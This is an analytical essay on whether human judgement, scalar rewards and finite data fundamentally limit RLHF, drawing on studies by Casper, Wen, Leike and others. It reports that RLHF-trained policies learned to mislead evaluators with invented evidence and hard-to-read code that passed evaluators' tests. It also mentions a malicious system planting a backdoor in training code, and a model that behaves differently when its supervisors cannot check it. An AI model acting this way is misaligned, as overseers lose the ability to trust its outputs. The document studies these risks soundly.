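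The survey's stated purpose partly answers this question. Casper and colleagues write that they are concerned with RLHF more as a practical method for aligning deployed systems than as a basic technique for studying alignment. Their labels are therefore most naturally read as applying to roughly what companies were doing in 2023. On that reading the labels are not arbitrary, but they are tied to the practice of that time. A developer whose raters now work with AI assistants cannot simply carry over the 2023 label for hard tasks. The developer has to find out whether the assistants enable people to judge work that they could not judge alone, and experiments can test that.

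## Is human judgement itself the limit?

A reward model learns which answers people approve of and has no other information about whether an answer is good. If a patient would benefit from a dull, accurate answer about a drug, but raters prefer a confident, wrong one, the training signal favours the wrong one. How serious this is depends on which of the raters' mistakes carry over into the trained model.

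### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, and they pick the incorrect one 30% of the time through carelessness unrelated to what the answers contain. The share who choose the correct answer will usually land within about nine percentage points of 70% with 100 comparisons, and within one point with 10,000. Under the standard formula, training moves the gap between the two rewards towards $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. This gap is smaller than it would be with perfect raters, but the correct answer still scores higher, and more labels make that more certain.

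Now suppose the raters are attentive but tend to trust a confident tone, and 55% of them prefer the incorrect answer because it sounds surer. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that a majority will pick the correct answer. With 10,000, that chance is practically zero, and the reward gap settles near $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ in favour of the incorrect answer. Collecting more labels therefore makes the reward model more likely to rank the incorrect answer higher.

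The attentive raters' errors differ because they correlate with features of the answer that a model can detect, such as its tone, its length or an invented statistic. The reward model can then learn that raters generally approve of confident answers and apply this to questions no rater has seen. A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it, but Casper and colleagues expect people who judge advanced systems to err in unknown ways.

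### How much do raters miss?

Casper and colleagues claim that people cannot evaluate hard tasks well. As support, they cite an OpenAI experiment in which, they report, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. In that experiment, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters received a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a short summary of one aspect of it, and were asked to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others. For one set, the writers deliberately included a flaw that would be hard to spot, and later checked whether the raters had found it. Raters working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time.

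That result is even worse than the one in the survey, though it concerns flaws that people planted, while the survey describes summaries that a model produced. The task may not have been hard, however. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news, and the raters were told to read only as much as they needed. Jan Leike, one of the experiment's co-authors, wrote in his essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the task isn't hard for humans, and suggested that the raters may not have been very careful. If he is right, the experiment is mostly evidence of carelessness, which the survey calls tractable. Showing that the limitation is fundamental would require a task at which careful people fail.

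### Can a policy learn to exploit these errors?

Saunders and colleagues did not train a policy to win their raters' approval, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closer to doing so in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic reward that stands in for that person during training. RLHF optimises only the last.

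Their first task was answering questions about long passages. The policy, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. The second task was writing programs to solve puzzles, for which Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they had seen people check each program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts on the programs, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

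Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people hired online had three minutes per answer and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
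|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

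Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that fooled people rose much less. This suggests that the proxy for approval, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage.

However, people also supplied the standard of correctness. For each question, three to five readers with no time limit had settled the right answer, and people had written the full set of tests for the programs. A passage of average length in the question task would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the evaluators had three. The answers were therefore within human ability to judge, and the experiment shows that hurried judgement was less accurate than patient judgement.

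In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more damaging objection. They checked the code and found that, in the question task, the policy saw only the opening of each passage and the reward models saw none of it. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough to answer the questions. The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, so training could only improve how persuasive the arguments sounded.

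Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. But they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, so the original result probably depended partly on the older model too.

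The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this, and that those judges had other help.

I think this seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces these effects, but it does not settle the matter. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Their improved policy still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. The researchers also accept that optimising for human approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

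Together, the two studies suggest that how much a policy exploits its raters' weaknesses depends on what else could earn it approval. Being right was a good way to win approval when the reward model had the passage, but without it the reward model was much like a person judging work far beyond their understanding. The original set-up may therefore be a poor model of how developers trained chatbots in 2024 but a better model of the hard tasks that worry Casper and colleagues.

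Wen and colleagues trained small models and warn that future systems might become better at misleading people. A more persuasive model would not necessarily lead raters to approve more errors, since it could also argue well for true claims. But it would be better able to win approval for a wrong answer.

### Leike's argument and the reply to it

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives a reason to expect trouble even if today's raters do well. As AI improves, it can attempt harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Eventually AI systems will do work that people cannot check, and Leike expected RLHF to start failing then. Developers can delay this by hiring better raters and giving them more time, but only to a limited extent.

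He replied in the same talk that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but checking a reported bug is much easier if an assistant points to the line and names an input that breaks it. A developer could therefore train assistants on tasks that people can judge alone, use them to help people judge harder tasks, and train stronger assistants on those judgements. This is the idea behind recursive reward modelling.

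In his essay, Leike gives examples from many fields where judging is easier than doing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His most interesting example is academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, might take over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

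I think the peer review figure is weaker than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the submissions would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right, because they may share a bias, and more labels can't remove a shared bias.

Leike lists exceptions to his own claim that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market. A malicious system might hide a backdoor in training code by controlling the random numbers the code uses, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. Leike also leaves open whether checking a program is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot safely run it.

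These exceptions are few but important for RLHF. Spectators can see the score and buyers can try the phone, so they have evidence that the player or manufacturer does not control. A rater reading a long argument often has only the argument, which training has shaped to win approval. Leike concedes that material designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary material, and RLHF can produce deceptive material without anybody intending it.

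Another objection is that a model may make accurate predictions it cannot explain. Suppose a model predicts very accurately how drugs affect the body and designs a new one, but cannot give reasons that a person could follow. An assistant of similar ability would not help, because it could not explain the prediction either. Leike answers that people should reject work that comes without evidence they can check. This would be safe, but they would also reject some good drugs.

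It also requires raters to notice when a task is too hard for them to judge. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, training the model made evaluators more likely to be completely confident that a wrong answer was right. Leike himself calls knowing when to trust an assistant a core open part of the problem. A capable model might recognise that its supervisors can't check a task, and behave differently on it.

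### Does assistance help?

Saunders and colleagues tested the simplest form of assistance. Some raters read eight model-written criticisms of a summary before listing its flaws. When the summary contained a planted flaw, these raters found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The assisted raters took only slightly longer. They also found fault with 78% of the summaries written by the same model, compared with 54% for unassisted raters.

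The assisted raters might simply have accepted whatever the model proposed. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every criticism. These writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted raters', so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. Still, assisted raters missed more than half of the planted flaws, even though they could have read the texts in full.

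The experiment also revealed a limit in the assistant, which can only help a rater with problems it can describe. A model could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. Leike calls the gap surprisingly small but is worried that it does not shrink.

Other forms of assistance have a mixed record. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Their judges could not read the whole story, but they had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The tool may matter as much as the debate, because it gave the judges evidence that the debaters could not fake.

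*LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers, studies models that help people find bugs in code. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assistance, unlike the one by Saunders and colleagues, have not tested whether it helps with subtle errors that mislead people. That test matters most here, because an assistant may be good at catching ordinary bugs and much worse at catching those that people miss because they look right.

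### What would make the limit fundamental?

The claim that human judgement is the limit can mean at least three things:

- Unaided people cannot judge some of the outputs a policy produces.
- People cannot judge some outputs even with the best assistance.
- No training signal that ends in human approval can tell good outputs from bad ones on the hardest tasks.

The evidence supports the claim about unaided people, but the experiments show only that raters working as they usually do, with limited time or care, miss many errors. None of the experiments used a task that patient people could not judge, and it would be difficult to design one. Leike explains that researchers want tasks that are real, too hard for people to evaluate directly, and known to have a right answer, and that these requirements conflict. If people cannot judge the answer, researchers usually have no other way to find out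 what it is. So for superhuman work, the claim rests on Leike's argument about rising difficulty. I find that argument convincing, because better AI does not improve an unaided person's judgement.

Whether assisted people face the same limit is an open question. The rise from 27% to 45% shows that assistance can help, but assisted people still missed 55% in 2022. We can infer little about current assistants from either figure. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. They did not know whether this would hold if developers used reinforcement learning on both the model that answers and the model that criticises. We would learn more from an experiment that trained a policy to win the approval of assisted raters and then counted the errors those raters missed.

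The claim about every signal that ends in human approval is too strong. A mathematician who cannot follow a proof can still reliably approve it because a proof-checking program has accepted it, though whether this would still be RLHF is a matter of definition. The example of the unexplained drug supports a narrower claim, that human approval fails where the model has no evidence that a person could use. There may be many such tasks, but nobody has measured how common they are.

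The survey calls raters' limits on hard tasks fundamental. If raters can have help, that is a prediction about how well the help will work, and it is as uncertain as the evidence on assistance. The survey's other claim, that people can always be misled, is more likely to be true but less informative, because a developer needs to know how far raters' approval differs from actual benefit and whether training increases the difference.

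Leike proposes a way to measure part of this. A developer takes real questions and answers, plants a subtle flaw in some answers, and randomly assigns raters to work with or without an assistant. The difference in the share of flaws each group finds shows how much the assistant helps on that kind of task. However, planted flaws may differ from the ones that training produces, and an assistant might spot them only because they look artificial. A good score would not show that raters can catch a policy that has learned what they overlook.

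## Is a single scalar reward the limit?

Even if every rater judged every answer correctly, the developer would still have to turn those judgements into one number per answer, because that is what a reward model outputs. Critics often merge three complaints about this step: one person's values may not fit on a single scale, several people's values may not fit on the same scale, and comparisons between two answers may leave out information that a scale could have held.

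### One person's values

The case for a single number rests on the reward hypothesis. As the computer scientist Richard Sutton put it in 2004, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible courses of events, including gambles between them. Under their assumptions, a reward can reproduce the ranking exactly when the ranking meets five conditions:

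- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two options, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same flip between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
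- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same event to the start of two courses of events multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee a value for every complete course of events. The fifth makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone. This fifth axiom matters little for a chatbot, because the reward model normally scores a whole answer together with the question.

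Completeness is doubtful for some values. People may be unable to say whether a just outcome is better than a merciful one, without finding the two equally good. A slight improvement to one would settle a tie, but someone who cannot compare them may stay undecided. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that involve incomparable values. In RLHF, if the interface makes a rater pick one of two answers, the dataset records a preference that the rater may not have had.

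Independence fails when a goal includes a hard limit. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to be as helpful as possible, provided that its average safety score is at least zero. Policy A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and policy B scores 3 and −1. The developer prefers A, because B breaks the limit. A cautious policy C scores 0 and 3. A system that uses A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. Mixing B and C equally gives 1.5 and 1. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the developer prefers the one containing B, which is more helpful. No single reward can reproduce both preferences.

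Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a goal combines several rewards, a single reward can rank all policies the same way only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes hard limits, strict priorities and any rule for raising the lowest reward.

How much this matters depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is one fixed way of behaving, a reward can always express it by giving +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate consider this case trivial. They want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training rarely finds the best one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) defines a task in three other ways, and for each it gives tasks that no reward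 computed from the latest step can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that test whether such a reward exists for a particular task.

Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental partly because of "troubles with the reward hypothesis", for which they cite Bowling and colleagues and earlier work by Skalse and Abate. But Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. They also reject the argument that it fails because people choose irrationally, since someone can pursue a coherent goal badly. Casper and colleagues' other reason, that nobody can model the context of human judgements perfectly, concerns the reward model's input. The model could take in more context and still output a single number.

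### Values that are not yet settled

The Yale philosopher L. A. Paul raised a harder case after a talk at the university by Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. The forum post *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* transcribes the exchange. Christian had described the 2017 experiment in which raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing the better of two videos. Paul pointed out that the raters already knew what a backflip was. She was worried about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet. People describe these badly in advance, and they can invalidate earlier judgements about what is better.

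Christian replied by discussing calibrated uncertainty, meaning models whose confidence matches how often they are right. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C differs from encountering something that fits none of those categories.

One commenter didn't see why this was a criticism of RLHF, since a developer could use RLHF to train a model to ask when it is confused about someone's preferences. This is a good answer when the person has a preference that the model doesn't know. It works with a scalar reward, because the reward model only has to score a sensible question above a guess.

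Another commenter replied that preferences are sometimes underdetermined. Several futures may be equally compatible with how people have been so far, and choosing one creates a preference instead of discovering it. Asking helps less here because the person has no answer yet, and the wording of the question might push them towards one. A further reply added that the model has to be uncertain in the right situations. A developer could train it on many rare and extreme events, but only on events that somebody had thought of, which brings back Paul's objection.

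These problems don't depend on the reward being a single number. Ten reward models trained on last year's judgements would be as out of date as one. The commenter who raised underdetermined preferences similarly called the problem a criticism of aligning AI to preferences or intent in general.

### Three raters and a cycle

Difficulties also arise among people whose individual preferences are perfectly orderly. Suppose three raters rank three answers:

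| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would capture any one of these rankings, since each is transitive. But when the developer pools the comparisons, the resulting preferences are intransitive: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three.

The standard formula predicts that A beats B 67% of the time only if A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Likewise, B's reward must exceed C's, and C's must exceed A's, by the same amount. Differences around a cycle always add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08, so no rewards can fit. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted 67%. More comparisons from the same three raters would not close that gap.

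The scores are wrong as predictions, but a tie is defensible, since each answer is one rater's favourite and another's last choice. The policy still has to produce an answer, though. When the rewards are equal, optimisation with a KL penalty keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the three answers, so the text the base model learned from determines which answer the policy favours.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It proves that, even when hidden context is present, standard training with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. The answers in the cycle tie because each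 wins half of its comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income, and the information takes 1 unit of value from each of them but gives each low-income student 20. The average effect is a gain of 3.2, but the information loses 80% of comparisons, so training discourages the chatbot from providing it. The researchers add that raters can sometimes gain influence under this voting rule by misreporting their preferences.

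### The impossibility result for a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on how badly one reward serves a group. They compare a policy trained only for that group with a policy trained on everybody's pooled preferences, and they evaluate both using the group's own reward. For group $u$, they state that the difference satisfies

$$\text{gap}_u \ge K\,\frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon}{\beta^2}$$

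Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from other people's, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor $K$ combines several positive constants that depend on the reward model's features and the optimisation problem. The gap is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

An example with two groups shows this averaging. Suppose a minority supplies 10% of the comparisons and prefers answer A 90% of the time, while the majority prefers it 20% of the time. A then wins 27% of the pooled comparisons, which is 63 points below the minority's rate, or 90% of the 70-point gap between the groups.

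The result assumes that the reward is a linear function of bounded features, that choices follow the standard formula, and that the data are unlimited. The group must also differ from some other group by more than anyone else does, so the bound does not cover groups in the middle. The proof also assumes that one reward fits the pooled preferences exactly, which the cycle shows isn't always possible. The harm to minorities therefore arises even without cycles.

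The exact formula is uncertain. In the proof sketch, the gap grows with the square of the mismatch between the rewards, which would seem to give the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, a smaller quantity. Either form gives a positive gap.

The standard of comparison matters more, because the theorem compares a shared policy with one made for a single group. If two groups want opposite answers to the same question, no shared policy can match that standard for both, however many rewards the developer uses. The theorem is therefore as much about having one policy as about having one reward. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning a reward for each group does not by itself produce a policy that treats the groups fairly.

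Their remedy starts with several reward models. The developer assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its raters' comparisons, and repeats. This requires a record of who made each comparison. Then, at each step of policy training, the developer finds the group of raters with the lowest reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

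The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to write film reviews. In the simulated feedback, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the two preferences are compatible, the experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when its wishes don't conflict with the majority's, but it doesn't test a real conflict.

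The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the raters. When two groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies for three pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4, judging by the smaller group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's:

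| Pair of groups | One reward, ten-to-one data | One reward, balanced data | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

MaxMin gave the smaller group the best result each time, but balancing the data while keeping a single reward achieved about half to four-fifths of that improvement. Much of the harm came from the groups' proportions in the data, which a developer can change by recruiting or weighting raters differently. The test used only 50 instructions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

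A single reward can come so close partly because, with a KL penalty, the optimal MaxMin policy is also optimal for a particular weighted sum of the groups' rewards. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who require agreement on the ranking of all policies, not just on the best one. But the developer doesn't know the right weights in advance and has to solve the MaxMin problem to find them.

### What comparisons leave out

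Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with two types of action. The rater always judges type A to be worth 1, and judges type B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases but overlooks its value in the other 60% and judges it to be worth 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training gives A a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's. B's judged value has a higher average, 4, but a lower median, 0, and comparisons favour the type with the higher median.

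Suppose answer A is always worth 1, while answer B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A scalar reward could represent the correct averages, 1 for A and 4 for B, but comparison data doesn't contain enough information to recover them. If B were worth 1.1 instead of 10 in its good cases, it would still win exactly 40% of the comparisons, but its average would be 0.44 and A would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also prove that training does rank answers by their average when hidden context makes every answer's value vary independently and with the same spread. The example doesn't meet this condition because A's judged value never varies and B's varies a great deal.

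Asking raters for scores would put B ahead of A and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. But if raters overlook real value, B may be worth 10 every time, and an average score of 4 would still understate its value. Casper and colleagues caution that raters use the numbers inconsistently. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Wilde and colleagues in which people used a slider to show the strength of a preference.

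Scores also change whose preferences count most. In the Pell Grant example, they would let a minority with a great deal at stake outweigh a mildly annoyed majority. But they would give the same power to a minority with extreme and harmful wishes, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A rater who understood the system could also exaggerate, writing 100 instead of 10, to gain influence.

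### Replacing the number and keeping the rest

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a distribution of possible values for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagreed or were judging by different standards. The team tested this by pooling two sets of comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, without labeling which standard applied to each pair.

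They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A standard model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, and one of the distributional models did so 32.1% of the time. But when they scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from using the distribution cautiously. These figures measure how reward models rank prepared answers, and a policy trained on those models might behave differently.

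The bottom 1% point is a single number, so the policy would still train on a scalar. The same is true of MaxMin, where each update uses one group's reward. Both methods keep information about disagreement for longer, then reduce it to a number by a rule the developer chose deliberately, which addresses some of the complaints. A developer who wants a hard limit on harm can train separate rewards for helpfulness and safety and enforce the limit during policy training. Casper and colleagues list constraints and multiple objectives among their remedies. Whether the result still counts as RLHF depends on the definition, but it can use both human feedback and reinforcement learning.

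Adjusting the reward for each group can resolve some conflicts between groups but not others. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha et al., 2025) describes raters in San Francisco who find a direct answer helpful and raters in Tokyo who find the same answer impolite. A reward model that took the user's location as an input could score the answer differently in each place, so each user could have the style they prefer. But suppose one group thinks the chatbot should help people write satire of religion, and another thinks it should help nobody do so. Giving each group its own chatbot would not satisfy the second group, because it objects to what other people receive.

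This is why Casper and colleagues treat the problem as one for alignment as a whole. A developer who trained on demonstrations, or wrote the rules by hand, would face the same disagreement. Casper and colleagues compare this to democracy, which generally fails to satisfy people with diverse preferences but which people tend to accept more readily than less democratic alternatives. They recommend using social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions, to judge whether the way RLHF combines preferences is acceptable.

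That theory also suggests that the survey's heading, "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans", is slightly too strong. Skalse and Abate describe a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences all fit utility functions, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. One reward can therefore express a compromise for a whole society, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

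Sahoo and colleagues argue that the resources needed for training are a further obstacle. Their position paper, which reports no training experiments, claims that no RLHF system can represent diverse values, remain practical to train, and withstand attacks and changing conditions all at once. They estimate that current systems use between 1,000 and 10,000 samples of human feedback, and that representing the world's population would take 10 to 100 million. However, they call a policy representative if the reward model's estimate of its value is close to the average across people. If 90% of people value a policy at 10 and the rest at 0, an estimate of 9 meets this standard perfectly. A single scalar can do that, so their argument is about the resources needed to learn an average, and it would apply even if a single reward were enough. They suggest, among other directions, combining separate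 modules for regional cultures with a universal safety module, but people who disagree about satire would also disagree about what belongs in the universal module.

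## Would unlimited training data remove the problem?

If a developer could afford any number of human judgements, some of RLHF's failures would disappear and others would not. Casper and colleagues do not separate them when they argue that no finite sample can perfectly cover an unlimited range of cases, which is their reason for calling misgeneralisation fundamental. The argument is right, but it runs together several difficulties that respond differently to more data:

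- **Sampling error:** the model's estimates are off by chance because it has seen too few examples. More examples of the same kind reduce this error.
- **Distribution shift:** the cases the model meets in use differ from its training cases. More training cases of the old kind do not bring the two closer.
- **Non-identifiability:** several reward functions fit the feedback equally well, however much of it the developer collects.
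- **A limited budget:** the developer must choose between many cheap judgements and fewer informative ones.

### How quickly more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how performance grows with the number of comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the rater, so they knew the "true" score of every answer, and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the smaller reward models to pick the best answer from pools of different sizes. They then recorded how far the rater's score for the chosen answer exceeded the average.

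The best gain rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity is 2.53 for 600 comparisons and 3.55 for 300,000. If the curve continued, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons to get the same improvement again.

Their theory explains why progress is so slow. It treats the true reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons give information only about the answers that appear in them, at most $2M$ of them. The developer can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. If a share $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt, the gain over the base model satisfies

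$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$$

The right-hand side has no maximum, so under these assumptions more comparisons always raise the ceiling a little. The remaining sampling error therefore depends on how much one can spend on comparisons. The shape of the curve is less certain, because for the smallest reward model a formula using $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as one using $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The results may also differ for human raters, because the rater here was a machine with one consistent set of preferences.

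With less uniform data, some measures stop improving. *WorldPM* (2025) describes preference models trained on about 15 million examples from public forums. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting deceptive features but showed no such trend in predicting the subjective preferences of small groups of raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on almost all the popular public preference datasets combined did not beat one trained on the project's own curated mixture. The project had reason to favor its own mixture, but both findings suggest that part of the error is not sampling error.

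### Two rewards that fit the same feedback

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on comparisons of medical answers. In every pair, the better answer is correct and cites a source, and the worse one is wrong and cites nothing. Here are two reward functions the model could learn:

| Answer | Reward for being correct | Reward for citing a source |
|---|---|---|
| Training: correct, cites a source | 1 | 1 |
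| Training: wrong, no source | 0 | 0 |
| New case: correct, no source | 1 | 0 |
| New case: wrong, cites a source | 0 | 1 |

Both functions score the preferred answer 1.0 higher in every training pair, so both assign probability 0.73 to the rater's choice and have the same loss, 0.31 per pair. Another million pairs of this kind would not distinguish them. In the new case, one function prefers the correct answer and the other prefers the wrong one, so a few comparisons like it would help the developer more than any amount of the existing kind of data.

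The problem can remain even when raters compare every possible pair of answers and never make a mistake. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. An error-free rater makes the same choices under both, preferring C to B and B to A. Now suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, and the chatbot can either give a hedged answer worth as much as B or guess what the user meant, which is equally likely to produce A or C. The guess is worth 5 on average, so the chatbot should guess under the first function, where hedging is worth 1, and hedge under the second, where it is worth 9. No number of error-free comparisons between answers reveals which function is right.

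*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions are consistent with each kind of feedback. It shows that raters who make mistakes can reveal more about the reward function than raters who don't. Under the standard formula, raters err more often when two answers are close in value. They would choose an answer worth 10 over one worth 9 about 73% of the time, and over one worth 1 practically always. With unlimited comparisons, these frequencies determine the whole reward function except for differences that don't matter to a chatbot, such as a constant added to every answer's score.

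Casper and colleagues cite this work for their claim that many reward functions can fit even unlimited feedback. That is true of feedback in general, but the remaining ambiguity is harmless for comparisons that follow the standard formula exactly. Real raters may not follow it, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the precise form of the errors. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) relaxes the formula by giving each answer its own average value and its own spread of values. Doubling every average and every spread then leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix the scale. The paper therefore adds labels for single answers, which indicate how often an answer clears each of two fixed standards. Together these determine both the average and the spread.

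In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that unlimited data and computing power cannot always make up for the information missing from comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The model cannot always tell in advance which strategy a question needs. For any such model, and any algorithm that learns only from error-free comparisons, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable result by a large factor. The lower bound on this factor grows in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The bound also holds under one kind of rater noise, so errors do not always supply the missing information.

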